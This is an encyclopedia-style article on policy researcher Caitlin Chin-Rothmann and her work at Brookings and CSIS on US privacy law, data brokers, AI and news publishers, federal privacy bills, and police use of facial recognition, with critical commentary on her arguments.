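# Caitlin Chin-Rothmann: career and work on data privacy, surveillance and AI

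## Education, posts and range of work

Caitlin Chin-Rothmann is an American technology policy researcher who writes about what personal data companies collect, what they infer from it, and who else can use it. She was a research analyst at the Brookings Institution and then a fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), both policy research organizations in Washington. She published as Caitlin Chin until at least June 2023. Most of her writing concerns United States law, often in comparison with the European Union or China.

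Her work bears on the governance of artificial intelligence because so much AI depends on information about people. An insurer needs customer records to predict who will fall ill. Facial recognition software identifies people by comparing photographs of their faces. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on text from across the web, including plenty about private individuals. Rules about personal data therefore often apply to AI too, even if the legislators who wrote them never had AI in mind. Chin-Rothmann came to AI through these rules, and she writes much more about statutes, government contracts and business models than about the engineering of AI systems.

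### Education and the thesis on trade

Chin took a BA in government and Spanish at the University of Maryland, then a master's degree in public policy at Georgetown University's McCourt School, according to the biographical note in her *Surveillance for Sale* (2023), a CSIS report on the sale of personal data to governments. While at McCourt she was a senior online editor of the Georgetown Public Policy Review, which has also published her work.

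Her master's thesis, *Examining National Privacy Laws in the Context of International Trade*, addressed the claim that a country's privacy rules affect its foreign trade, which officials, companies and scholars had been making with little data. Strict rules could plausibly reduce trade because they add costs and can block the data transfers that banks, software firms and airlines rely on. They could also increase trade by making foreign customers and regulators more willing to let data in. Chin predicted that, holding other factors constant, places with stronger privacy laws would both export and import more commercial services. She tested this on 202 countries or territories from 2005 to 2018, using World Bank and World Trade Organization figures.

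The results generally supported her prediction, but she warned that some data were missing and that she could not control for every confounding variable (a third factor that affects both things being studied). The second problem is serious because rich countries with large service industries tend both to trade more services and to pass more privacy laws. A country may also pass a privacy law because it already does a lot of business with the European Union, which restricts the transfer of personal data to places with weak protection. The correlation therefore cannot show that passing a law raises trade, but it does weaken the claim that strong privacy laws are incompatible with a healthy trade in services.

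The paper won a student award in 2020 at TPRC48, the 48th Research Conference on Communications, Information, and Internet Policy. Three years later, Chin was still arguing that firmer privacy rules would be good for American business. As an example, she cited the uncertainty that followed Schrems I and Schrems II, two rulings by the EU's highest court that threatened to curtail transatlantic data flows.

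### From Brookings to CSIS

At Brookings she worked in the Center for Technology Innovation. The Georgetown Public Policy Review, in an interview published on July 30, 2021, introduced her as a recent graduate and a research analyst at the center who contributed to work on privacy, AI, broadband and competition. Her main job was to follow privacy bills in Congress and the states. She was publishing with Brookings by 2020, when she, Cameron Kerry, John Morris Jr. and Nicol Turner Lee proposed a national privacy law in "Bridging the gaps".

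Chin-Rothmann won a 20/20 Visionaries Award in December 2021. Public Knowledge (2021), an advocacy group for technology policy in the public interest, gave the awards to 20 "future leaders" in the field to mark its twentieth anniversary. The group looked for demonstrated impact as well as promise, and for experience in places such as think tanks, government or technology journalism.

She had moved to CSIS by the following summer. In July 2022 the House Judiciary Committee held a hearing on the government's access to personal data, and Chin introduced herself as a CSIS fellow in *Digital Dragnets*, her written statement. She also referred to Turner Lee, with whom she had recently written about police surveillance, as a former Brookings colleague. The committee's record lists her statement among those that the chair, Jerrold Nadler, submitted, separately from the witnesses' testimony.

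CSIS is a bipartisan nonprofit that works mainly on national security. Her fellowship in its Strategic Technologies Program covered a wider range of subjects than her work at Brookings. Her listed interests in 2023 were the dealings between government agencies and companies that sell data, the future of news, and the role of technology platforms in countering harmful content. CSIS takes no policy positions, so the recommendations in her reports are her own. She also wrote for outlets such as *Slate* and *Barron's* and commented for the *New York Times*, CNN and the BBC.

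As part of her job at CSIS, Chin-Rothmann hosted or co-hosted six episodes of its interview podcast, *This Does Not Compute*, between September 2023 and February 2024, on subjects ranging from election content on social media to immersive technologies. In May 2024, she and her colleague James Andrew Lewis started a monthly series, *The Digital Dispatch*. Its three listed episodes cover data sales and TikTok, deepfakes, and privacy and AI. The last episode, from July 25, 2024, is her latest dated work on the CSIS site.

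Her change of byline can complicate a search for her work. The title page of *Surveillance for Sale* (June 2023) reads "Caitlin Chin", but CSIS's website now lists the author as Chin-Rothmann. She was using the longer name by February 2024, when it appeared in a notice of a CSIS event that month from the Hayden Center (2024) at George Mason University.

CSIS now calls her a former fellow, and a June 2026 copy of its *Resident Experts and Staff* page does not list her. Outdated pages at Brookings and Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, still describe her as a CSIS fellow. No first-hand page on her next post was found.

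### Ukraine, the news business and antitrust

Most of Chin-Rothmann's writing at CSIS related to American privacy law, but not all of it. *Ukraine's Rapid Digitalization* (February 2024), which she wrote with Flacks and other colleagues, considers what should happen after the war to the digital systems Ukraine had built. Her program and CSIS's Human Rights Initiative produced the report jointly, with funding from the Open Society Foundations. It recommends that Ukraine continue to protect online government services and critical private infrastructure from attack, make digital services accessible to all Ukrainians, discuss with citizens what limits surveillance technology should have in peacetime, and keep moving toward EU standards on privacy and surveillance.

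People under invasion may accept forms of monitoring that they would refuse in ordinary life, and a government that has the tools has little reason to give them up unprompted once the war ends. Ukraine does face outside pressure to limit monitoring, because it wants to join the EU and must meet benchmarks on privacy and human rights to get in. Chin-Rothmann could not point to similar pressure when she wrote about the United States. She moderated the launch discussion, CSIS's *A Human Rights Approach to Ukraine's Rapid Digitalization*, whose panel included a lawyer from the campaign group Privacy International and an adviser to Ukraine's digital ministry.

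Her work on journalism deals more directly with AI. In CSIS's *Navigating the Risks of Artificial Intelligence on the Digital News Landscape* (2023), she argued that the danger to newspapers comes largely from the companies that stand between them and their readers. Google had about 92 percent of the world's search market and may have supplied more than a third of publishers' online traffic. If a search engine uses AI to answer a question, fewer people click through to the newspaper that did the reporting, and the newspaper loses advertising revenue. Publishers had already lost traffic this way on social media. Facebook changed its ranking algorithm in January 2018 to favor posts from personal connections, and within six months traffic had fallen by 13 percent at BuzzFeed and 12 percent at ABC News.

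She also saw a risk that executives might use chatbots to justify cutting staff, even though the chatbots could not do a journalist's job. Another risk was that junk websites could publish machine-written articles at almost no cost and draw advertising money away. The ratings firm NewsGuard had counted at least 437 sites using generative AI in this way by August 2023. Her argument about staff cuts has aged less well than the one about search traffic, because it relied on the weakness of the models at the time. The ChatGPT she described had no internet connection and no information from after 2021. The argument about search traffic still applies as models improve, since better answers give readers less reason to click.

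Several governments had decided to make platforms pay publishers for links, which Chin-Rothmann thought was a mistake. Canada's parliamentary budget officer expected the country's Online News Act to bring news organizations $329 million a year, but they had lost an estimated $4.9 billion between 2010 and 2022. That income also depended on the platforms' cooperation, and Meta announced within hours of the law's passage that it would shut off news for Canadian users. Charging for links gives platforms a reason to show fewer of them, and search engines can use generative AI to do without them. She was no more hopeful about copyright payments from AI developers. Models learn from so much material that most writers would receive very little, probably only once, for permanent damage to their livelihoods.

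She instead wanted firm rules for the platforms on competition, AI, copyright and content moderation, along with public support for journalism. Her plan also covered privacy. If Google and Meta could no longer track people across the web, advertisers might go back to buying space by subject, placing diaper ads in a parenting magazine rather than targeting shoppers who had recently bought a pregnancy test. Some of the money would then return to publishers. The mechanism makes sense, though she didn't estimate how much money would move. She also noticed a gap in the privacy bills that Congress had been considering. Most of them predated ChatGPT and exempted publicly available information, so they might not have covered a developer that trained its model on public web pages.

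Her antitrust writing is more reserved. In CSIS's *Breaking Down the Arguments for and against U.S. Antitrust Legislation*, she set out the strongest arguments on each side of seven bills then before Congress, most of them aimed in practice at Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple and Meta. One bill would have stopped dominant platforms from favoring their own products, such as Google ranking its own flight search above a rival's. The House version banned the practice outright, while the Senate version required evidence of material harm to competition. A stricter bill, which cleared the House Judiciary Committee 21 to 20, would have barred platforms from selling their own goods in marketplaces they control. Another would have required the big platforms to prove that an acquisition was harmless before completing it. Critics feared this would hurt start-ups, and they had some evidence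 from a 2019 Silicon Valley Bank survey, in which 58 percent of the American start-ups that responded said their realistic long-term goal was to be acquired.

The ACCESS Act is the bill that touches her main subject most directly. It would have required large platforms to work with competing services and to let users take their data elsewhere. A person with ten years of photos and friends on Instagram is unlikely to switch to a new service if they have to leave all of it behind. But users could also move their data to a worse service. Facebook opened its platform to outside developers in 2007, and the consultancy Cambridge Analytica eventually exploited that access to target political advertisements. Supporters of the bill pointed out that the EU gives people a similar right to move their data, but the EU also has general limits on what the receiving company may do with it. The ACCESS Act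 had no such limits behind it.

### The legal background

The United States has no comprehensive privacy law governing how all companies handle personal information. It has separate laws for particular kinds of data, such as health, credit or children's data, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Many of the bills proposed to fill the gap rely on data minimization, the rule that an organization may collect, keep and share only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. The gap matters most with data brokers, companies that gather personal information, usually about people they have no direct dealings with, and sell or share it. American law has no single definition of a data broker, but Chin reported that 515 businesses had registered under California's definition by November 2022. Some brokers sell to government agencies. The Fourth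 Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires the government to get a warrant from a judge, based on probable cause, before a search, but an agency that buys data from a broker may never go before a judge. Chin-Rothmann therefore studies both what companies may do with personal data and what the government may get from them. She treats the two questions as connected because the government cannot buy data that companies were not allowed to keep.

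## A national privacy law as the starting point for regulating AI

Chin-Rothmann's case for starting AI regulation with a national privacy law grew out of the earlier problem of getting such a law through Congress. In *Bridging the Gaps* (2020), Kerry, Morris and colleagues compared two rival Senate proposals line by line and drafted a compromise. Chin was the third of the four authors.

Cameron Kerry, a visiting fellow at Brookings, had been general counsel of the Commerce Department under President Obama, and John Morris Jr. had worked on internet policy in the same department. Both contributed to the administration's proposed Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights and, according to Lawfare, led Brookings' Privacy Debate initiative. Nicol Turner Lee, a sociologist, later became director of the center where Chin worked. The report's basic framework is more Kerry's than Chin's. Kerry (2026) recalled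 in *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round* that he had already sorted the main disputes by complexity and level of agreement in 2019.

### The deadlock and the 2020 compromise

Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, introduced a privacy bill in November 2019, and Senator Roger Wicker, a Republican, released a draft of his own the same month. They agreed on much, but not on whether a federal law should displace state laws (preemption) or whether individuals should be able to sue over violations (a private right of action) or have to leave enforcement to regulators.

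Companies wanted a single set of national rules. Wicker's draft would have overridden every state law related to data privacy or security, apart from laws on data breaches. That would have undone decades of state law, including rules on library and school records. Consumer advocates didn't want to lose the protections that California and Illinois had passed while Congress did nothing. Cantwell's bill would have overridden only state laws that directly conflicted with it, and a state law that gave people more protection didn't count as a conflict, so companies would still have faced nearly as many sets of rules as before.

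Kerry and colleagues proposed that the federal law override inconsistent state laws on the collection, use, sharing and security of personal data, even those that protected people better. States would keep their laws on subjects such as consumer fraud, civil rights and student privacy. After eight years, they could also pass stronger privacy laws to supplement the federal one. Kerry and colleagues hoped this deadline would force Congress to revisit the law. They borrowed the idea from the 1996 amendments to the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a discouraging precedent. Industry lobbied against that deadline, and Congress removed it in 2003, shortly before it would have taken effect.

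The two sides were even further apart on lawsuits. Wicker's draft had no private right of action, while Cantwell's bill let people claim $100 to $1,000 per day, or their actual losses, with no special limits on who could sue. Businesses most feared class actions, in which a fixed sum for each violation can add up to a huge award. In 2019, a jury verdict over robocalls exposed the marketing company ViSalus to $925 million in damages. Advocates replied that regulators could not police the whole economy alone. The four authors agreed that enforcement would be an enormous job. They wanted at least 500 more staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), but the British privacy regulator already had more than 500 people for a country with a fifth of the population.

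Their compromise was to allow lawsuits but ask for more proof when the violation was less likely to hurt anyone directly:

| What the company did | What the person suing would have to show |
|---|---|
| Caused a recognized harm, such as financial loss, a highly offensive intrusion or illegal discrimination | The harm was reasonably foreseeable |
| Broke the main rules on data use, consent, security or civil rights | The company knew, or recklessly disregarded people's privacy or security |
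| Broke an administrative rule, such as the duty to appoint a privacy officer | The violation was willful or repeated |

People would usually have to complain to the company first and give it time to fix the problem. If they sued and won, they would normally recover their actual losses and legal costs, although a court could award up to $1,000 a day for willful or repeated violations. But the authors acknowledged that privacy losses are hard to price. Someone whose location history leaks may be unable to show that it cost them anything, so the right to sue would be worth little to many people.

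Both Senate proposals included data minimization, but they let companies justify much of their collection by describing it in a privacy policy, so a company could still set its own limits. In the report, Kerry and colleagues wanted an objective test, under which a company could use data for purposes reasonably foreseeable from its relationship with the person. A pharmacy could use your prescription records to warn you about a dangerous combination of drugs, for example, but you wouldn't expect it to sell those records to a life insurer.

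The plan already covered AI, and would require large companies to assess algorithms that could significantly affect people before using them and to audit the results afterward. The authors reasoned that discrimination becomes a privacy issue when it results from the use of personal information.

### The argument about AI

Four years later, Chin-Rothmann centered her case on the connection to AI in *Protecting Data Privacy as a Baseline for Responsible AI*, which CSIS published in July 2024. She began by arguing that the need for huge amounts of training data gives technology companies a reason to collect more personal information, make it more precise and keep it longer.

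Her main figure for this is wrong. She wrote that ChatGPT's training dataset had grown from 1.5 billion parameters in 2019 to 175 billion in 2020, but these are the sizes of two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-2 and GPT-3. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that change as it learns from its training data, so they don't measure the size of that data. Her argument doesn't depend on the mistake, because the datasets grew too. According to OpenAI's papers, GPT-2's dataset had about 40 gigabytes of text, while GPT-3's had 570 gigabytes of filtered web pages plus other sources.

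The argument depends on developers wanting personal data, and how much they want it varies by the type of AI. Chatbot developers need text and collect personal details along with it, but insurers using predictive systems need the details themselves, so they have a much stronger incentive to track people. Chin-Rothmann had some evidence that developers more generally want personal data, since major technology companies were changing their user agreements so that they could train algorithms on it.

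Chin-Rothmann next argued that algorithms can find patterns across seemingly unrelated data. A data broker might infer someone's income, religion or politics from their shopping, browsing and location. Removing names doesn't always keep people anonymous, because an algorithm can combine several sources or follow one device for a long time. She cited a predictive analytics company that had tracked supposedly anonymous phones for months and traced daily routines that could identify their owners. This is a problem for laws that protect only a list of sensitive facts, since a company can leave those facts out of its records and infer them from its other data.

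She then listed the harms that can follow. Criminals can use personal details to write more convincing scams or impersonate people. Companies can charge people different prices based on their predicted needs or risks. When lenders or government agencies use algorithms to decide who gets loans or public benefits, errors and biases in the training data can affect many people at once.

Chin-Rothmann used General Motors as her example of the pricing problem. Until March 2024, the company sold information about its customers' trip lengths, speed and other driving habits to data brokers, which affected the customers' insurance premiums. It is a good example because drivers could do little about harm from companies they had never dealt with. A strict minimization rule would have stopped the sale, as General Motors doesn't need to sell speed records to provide a car. But the case is a weak example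 of AI, because an insurer can charge more for speeding with a simple formula, and Chin-Rothmann didn't say what software the insurers used. Some careful drivers might also agree to share their data for a lower premium if asked.

She concluded that the United States needed binding rules for the companies that develop and use AI, and suggested four components for a federal law:

- a legal duty to understand and reduce both the privacy risks of algorithms and their actual effects
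- transparency about the use of personal data and about what the algorithms produce
- rules on which uses of AI surveillance to allow or prohibit, and with what safeguards
- individual rights to opt out of automated decisions and to request human review when reasonably feasible

None of these directly limits how much data a company can collect, which is odd because the argument begins with excessive collection. She had covered that point in her commentary on privacy legislation three months earlier. The right to opt out also fits poorly with the 2020 report's aim of moving the burden of protecting privacy from individuals to companies. The fourth component can work only if the second does, because a person who doesn't know that software rejected their loan application won't ask for a human to review it.

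### The comparison with Europe

All four components have a counterpart in EU law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's comprehensive privacy law, requires organizations to explain why they are processing personal data and to assess the risks. Its Article 22 lets people opt out of automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as decisions on credit or jobs. The AI Act, published in July 2024, adds rules based on how risky a use of AI is. It bans some uses, such as emotion recognition at work or school, and sets conditions for high-risk uses such as border control. Police may use live biometric identification in public places only in limited cases, such as searches for missing people.

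The United States mostly had voluntary guidelines and an October 2023 executive order that applied to federal agencies. Chin-Rothmann thought that similar privacy principles in the United States and Europe made this a natural area for cooperation. She was less sure that American companies would voluntarily apply European rules at home. They could adopt transparency requirements fairly easily, but limits on the use of personal data would interfere much more with their AI development.

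European law hadn't settled the hardest question either, which is what personal data developers may use to train AI. The GDPR doesn't automatically treat AI development as a legitimate reason to process personal data, and CSIS reported that OpenAI had faced legal challenges in Austria, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Poland. An American privacy law modeled on the GDPR could leave developers and the public with the same uncertainty unless Congress said clearly what data developers may use for training.

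### The American Privacy Rights Act

For a few months in 2024, Congress seemed to have a chance of passing much of what Chin-Rothmann wanted. In April, Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released a draft of the American Privacy Rights Act. In *Modernizing U.S. Commercial Privacy Standards for a Digital Economy*, published by CSIS that month, Chin-Rothmann called the draft a notable compromise between the parties.

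The draft would generally have let companies process personal data only if they needed it to provide a service someone had requested. Large companies would have had to check risky algorithms for unequal effects on protected groups and give the results to the FTC or Congress on request. People could have opted out of algorithmic decisions about matters such as housing, jobs and education. Chin-Rothmann liked this combination because it gave individuals a choice without leaving all the work to them.

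The draft looked a lot like the Brookings compromise on the two old disputes. It would have overridden state privacy laws that directly conflicted with it, presumably including California's, but kept state laws on consumer protection and civil rights. Individuals could have sued over some violations after giving the company 30 days to fix the problem, but the draft would have limited damages.

She had two main reservations about the draft. Its minimization rule had 15 "permitted purposes", including market research and product development. She gave the example of Shein, a fast fashion company that analyzes customers' past behavior to predict what they will buy. A company could argue that a great deal of tracking counts as market research. The draft also exempted companies that process data on behalf of government agencies, which could have included some data brokers.

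Chin-Rothmann also wanted any new law to be "a baseline and not a ceiling". She meant that Congress should keep revisiting the law as technology changed, though the phrase usually means that states should be free to pass stronger laws. Congress still had to decide how to treat small businesses, publicly available data and government purchases.

By late June, the draft's sponsors had removed the right to opt out of important AI decisions and the provisions against data-driven discrimination, and the committee then canceled a planned vote. Kerry attributed the bill's failure partly to the civil rights provision. Some Republicans opposed it, and when McMorris Rodgers removed it, Democrats and advocacy groups withdrew their support. Senator Ted Cruz opposed allowing private lawsuits, and word spread that the Republican leadership wouldn't take up the bill anyway.

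A similar bill had got further in 2022. The House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2, but Speaker Nancy Pelosi declined to bring it to the floor after California's leaders objected that it would preempt some of their state's protections. Disputes over civil rights and lawsuits helped to stop the 2024 bill. That failure is particularly awkward for Chin-Rothmann's argument because the sections that dealt most directly with AI were among those that divided the parties, so including AI rules may make a privacy bill harder to pass even though it may also make the law better.

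### Costs for developers and risks outside privacy law

Critics of strict data minimization worry that it would hold back AI. Developers often can't tell in advance which data will be useful, and a model may find valuable patterns in records that a company collected for another purpose. If the company may keep only what it needs for that purpose, those patterns will be missed. Competition with China adds to the concern. At a June 2026 hearing on a newer privacy bill, committee chair Brett Guthrie argued that the United States was competing with China to innovate, not with Europe to regulate (IANS, 2026, *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data*).

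Data minimization can even hinder efforts to make AI fairer. A bank can't easily check whether its lending model treats Black applicants worse if it doesn't know which applicants are Black. The EU clarified in the AI Act that organizations may use sensitive data to find and correct bias, and an American law would probably need a similar provision.

*How to Improve the American Privacy Rights Act* (2024), from the Washington technology policy institute ITIF, called for a federal privacy law but said that the 2024 bill needed important changes first. But the bill's exceptions already gave developers considerable room. If training a model counts as product development, data minimization would cost developers little and protect people less. Otherwise, the cost could be high, and Chin-Rothmann gave no estimate of it. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how Congress or the courts would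 define a few exceptions.

Another objection is that privacy law has nothing to do with many of the risks of AI. Someone can use a model to break into a computer network or help design a weapon without any personal data. A chatbot can give dangerous medical advice without having any information about the user. A privacy law might not even cover some of the harms Chin-Rothmann lists, since a scammer can imitate someone's voice from a public video and many privacy bills exempt public information.

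This is a strong objection to treating a privacy law as a complete AI policy, but she called such a law only a baseline. Open Technology Institute's *OTI Welcomes the New Comprehensive Federal Privacy Bill* (2024) likewise called such a law necessary for governing AI, which doesn't mean it would be enough. Her argument works best for systems that profile people or make decisions about them. It gives no reason to delay rules on other dangers until Congress agrees on privacy, and American states had already regulated some uses of AI without waiting for Congress.

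### The position in late 2026

Congress still hasn't passed a comprehensive privacy law. House Republicans wrote the latest major bill, the SECURE Data Act, without Democrats and introduced it on April 22, 2026. It would displace any state law that relates to its provisions and has no private right of action, as Zweifel-Keegan and Botero explained in *SECURE Data Act*. Wicker took a similar position on both points in 2019.

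Its minimization rule also has the weakness Chin and her co-authors criticized in 2020. Companies would have to limit collection to what is reasonably necessary for the purposes they disclose, but they would choose the purposes. According to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026), Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told the committee that this would let businesses keep doing what they want as long as they disclose it in a privacy policy. Cliff Bentz, a Republican member, admitted that he often scrolls through such policies and clicks "yes".

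The bill partly includes one of Chin-Rothmann's four components by letting people opt out of profiling used for decisions with legal or similar effects. But it omits risk assessments. Security Boulevard's *Hey Rocky, Watch Me Pull a Rabbit Out of My Hat* (2026) summarizes several complaints from California's privacy regulator, including this omission. Supporters rightly point out that 22 states have privacy laws and people elsewhere are left out. Even a weak federal law would give those people new rights, but Californians would lose some of theirs, including the ability to have all registered data brokers delete their information through a single request.

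By September, the chance of a comprehensive federal law passing before the end of the year was "vanishingly small", according to an expert quoted in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026). Meanwhile, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Alabama have passed laws that take effect in 2027, and Vermont has passed a broader one that takes effect in 2028. Each new law gives more state officials something to defend against federal preemption.

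Democrats then won at least 258 House seats in November, according to PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026). The SECURE Data Act will expire with the current Congress in early January unless it passes first, and Democrats will control the House committee that writes the next version. President Trump can still veto it. Kerry had suggested in April that a change of control might push both parties toward a deal, but noted that similar incentives had failed before.

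The argument over preemption has spread to AI. In June, a bipartisan House proposal would have blocked state AI laws for three years, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. Congress could therefore limit state regulation of AI before passing the national privacy law that Chin-Rothmann wanted to start with.

The executive order Chin-Rothmann discussed in 2024 told the White House budget office to examine how federal agencies buy and use commercially available information, and encouraged agencies to use technology that protects privacy. In April 2024 she warned that executive action on privacy could achieve only so much without legislation, because it didn't change what private companies could collect. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. The revocation added a simpler reason to prefer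 a law, since a new president can cancel an executive order in a day.

Europe has also had delays. An amendment postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review (July 2026) reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". This makes the EU a less advanced model than it looked in 2024, but it also supports Chin-Rothmann's case for a general privacy law as a foundation for AI rules. The postponement doesn't affect the GDPR, so a European whose loan application an algorithm rejects can still invoke Article 22 of that law.

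## Facial recognition and the unequal burden of surveillance

In "Police surveillance and facial recognition", Chin-Rothmann and Nicol Turner Lee argued for a national privacy law as a way to limit police surveillance. They presented the paper to the American Bar Association on April 8, 2022, and Brookings (2022) published it on April 12. Two years later, Chin-Rothmann presented such a law as a foundation for AI rules.

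Turner Lee, one of Chin's co-authors on "Bridging the gaps", was a senior fellow in Governance Studies at Brookings. She studies technology policy and how AI and poor access to digital services affect vulnerable groups. Chin had already written a Brookings post in December 2019 on guidelines for police use of facial recognition.

### A long history and new tools

Turner Lee and Chin began with the history of government surveillance. During the civil rights era, the FBI spied on activists such as Martin Luther King Jr. and Malcolm X, and collected details of their private lives unrelated to law enforcement. After 1941, the government used census data to find Japanese Americans and detain 120,000 people. After September 11, New York police and the CIA watched Muslim neighborhoods, mosques and student groups for more than six years, with few results. In 2020, the Department of Homeland Security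 sent drones and helicopters over protests against George Floyd's murder in at least 15 cities.

In most of these cases, officials chose whom to watch by race, religion or politics, which didn't require a faulty algorithm. Turner Lee and Chin wrongly blamed the China Initiative, a Justice Department program against espionage that began in 2018, for the false arrests of the scientists Xi Xiaoxing and Sherry Chen. The newspaper articles they cited on both cases date from 2015. The two cases still fit the broader pattern, which was older than the program.

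In 2021, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that about 20 of the 42 federal agencies with law enforcement officers used facial recognition. Private companies had widened the reach of surveillance. Clearview AI, a start-up, had copied billions of photos from sites such as Facebook and YouTube so that customers could upload a picture of a stranger and find other pictures of the same person. By 2021 it had worked with more than 3,100 federal and local agencies and had about 10 billion images, compared with the FBI's roughly 640 million. A police search could now turn up someone with no criminal record. Clearview has since claimed more than 70 billion images, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

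Amazon, Microsoft and IBM had promised to stop selling facial recognition to police, at least temporarily. Turner Lee and Chin didn't think this would achieve much, since police could buy the technology from other companies. Agencies could also buy people's location histories from data brokers without a warrant.

### Error rates and police databases

Facial recognition software turns each face into a set of numbers and scores how similar two sets are. To unlock, a phone compares the user's face only with the owner's. Police usually compare a picture of an unknown suspect with a whole database and get back a list of lookalikes. The software can miss a real match (a false negative) or link two different people (a false positive), and false positives are the main danger for innocent people.

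By December 2020, the *New York Times* had reported the wrongful arrests of three Black men, Nijeer Parks, Robert Williams and Michael Oliver, after false facial recognition matches. Turner Lee and Chin cited two studies as evidence that such errors were systemic.

The first study is weaker evidence than it looks, because it didn't measure how often police software picks out the wrong person. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested algorithms from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that guess whether a face is male or female. They found error rates of 20.8 to 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women but only 0.0 to 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. Deciding whether two photos show the same person is a different task. Press coverage generally missed the distinction, according to *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), and Turner Lee and Chin didn't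 mention it either.

In 2019, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that tests facial recognition, published results for 189 algorithms. Turner Lee and Chin reported that the American algorithms were significantly more likely to make errors on Black, Asian and Native American people than on white people. Biometric Update's *US continues lively debate over facial recognition and biometrics in law enforcement* objected that this was too general, because NIST had found no detectable difference in false positives for the best algorithms. NIST reported differences between groups for most algorithms, but said accuracy depended on the algorithm, its use and the data. The risk therefore depended a lot on which product a police department bought. Companies had no legal duty to allow outside tests, and Amazon didn't submit its Rekognition software to NIST even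 while licensing it to police.

Turner Lee and Chin cited NAACP figures showing that police were five times as likely to stop Black people as white people, and that Black and Latino people made up 56 percent of prisoners but 32 percent of the population. More stops and arrests mean that police search for people from these groups more often and that more of their mugshots end up in the databases police search.

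### Why accuracy would not make the practice fair

This led to the paper's most important claim, that police could use a nearly perfect system and still reproduce racial disparities. The example below shows how. It uses invented figures and assumes that each false match points to a different innocent person from the same group as the suspect.

| Invented figures for one city | Group A | Group B |
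|---|---|---|
| Residents | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Police searches per year for suspects from this group | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of searches that produce a false match | 1% | 1% |
| Innocent people flagged per year | 30 | 10 |

The software is equally accurate for both groups, but an innocent person in group A is three times as likely to become a suspect. If developers cut the error rate to 0.1 percent, the false matches fall to 3 and 1, but the ratio stays the same. If the database has twice as many photos of group A, each search for someone in that group has about twice as many chances to find an innocent lookalike, so the original 30 false matches become about 60. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* similarly warns that differences in error rates have a larger effect when the affected group appears in both the database and the searches.

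Whether the extra searches are unfair depends partly on the reason for them. A defender of the police could argue that officers search for whoever appears in footage of a crime, and that one group may appear more often. Turner Lee and Chin thought that stops and arrests already reflected biased policing. Their figures can't settle the question because they don't separate bias from differences in offending, and Turner Lee and Chin had no count of facial recognition searches by race. Either way, an innocent member of group A bears the extra risk.

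Turner Lee and Chin also did not estimate what police would lose by using the technology less. The loss could be considerable. New York police made 2,878 arrests resulting from facial recognition in the first five years they used it, and police in New Delhi used it to identify almost 3,000 missing children, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

### Bans, oversight and privacy law

Some of the measures that Turner Lee and Chin reviewed were bans. The George Floyd Justice in Policing Act, which the House passed in 2021, would have prohibited federal officers from using facial recognition in body cameras and patrol cars. Another bill would have stopped the federal government from using biometric surveillance unless a law authorized it. Minneapolis had barred its city government from buying facial recognition technology or knowingly using information from it. Maine had banned most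 government use of the technology, with exceptions for serious crimes, missing people and fraud.

The authors didn't call for a complete ban, and most of their own recommendations were about oversight:

- Federal agencies with law enforcement officers would assess how facial recognition and purchased location data affect marginalized groups.
- Local police would get training in racial bias and the limits of the software. The authors also pointed to a Georgetown proposal to let specially trained staff search for someone in surveillance footage if officers had a reasonable suspicion that the person had committed a felony.
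- Companies would audit their algorithms and the results for unequal effects.
- The Federal Trade Commission would study how biometric data affects civil rights and then write rules for companies.

The federal bills wouldn't have bound state and local police, and Congress has limited power over them. Turner Lee and Chin proposed regulating the companies that supply the police. A comprehensive privacy law could let everyone delete their photos from Clearview's database, which only Californians could do at the time. Data minimization would also leave companies with less information to sell or hand over.

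This is a clever way around the limits on Congress, but police also search photos that the government took itself. The Brookings paper includes the case of Willie Allen Lynch, a Black man whom Florida police identified with facial recognition. In 2018 an appeals court ruled that he had no right to see the other four people the software had suggested. According to the American Civil Liberties Union's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed over a later Florida arrest, detectives found Lynch through a county sheriff's system. By 2022 that system had more than 38.5 million images, including mugshots and driver's license photos, and at least 196 agencies could use it. A privacy law for companies would leave those photos in place and wouldn't entitle a defendant like Lynch to see the other matches.

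### Turner Lee's testimony in 2024

Turner Lee, who had served on a National Academies committee on facial recognition, addressed that gap when she testified to the US Commission on Civil Rights on March 8, 2024. In *Statement of Nicol Turner Lee* (2024), she cited six known false arrests from incorrect matches, all of Black people, and blamed them largely on faulty police procedures. In Robert Williams's case, for example, Detroit police had shown a photo lineup to a store contractor who hadn't seen the theft.

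Her testimony used the 2022 paper mainly for background, citing it for the FBI's surveillance of civil rights leaders and for figures on Clearview that were several years old by then. Her recommendations focused more on the police and the courts, and would apply whether a photo came from Clearview or a county jail. She wanted prosecutors to disclose the use of facial recognition to defendants, public defenders to have access to the technology, and the government to consider a compensation fund for people harmed by false matches. She also suggested that authorities might prohibit its use for low-level or nonviolent offenses.

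### Whether better software has solved the problem

Some critics thought the concern about bias was already out of date. Baker (2022), in *The Flawed Claims About Bias in Facial Recognition*, attributed the disparities largely to a couple of technical issues and argued that recent improvements showed this. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* attributed most errors to image-quality problems such as poor lighting or awkward angles, and said weak algorithms were less likely to reach the market.

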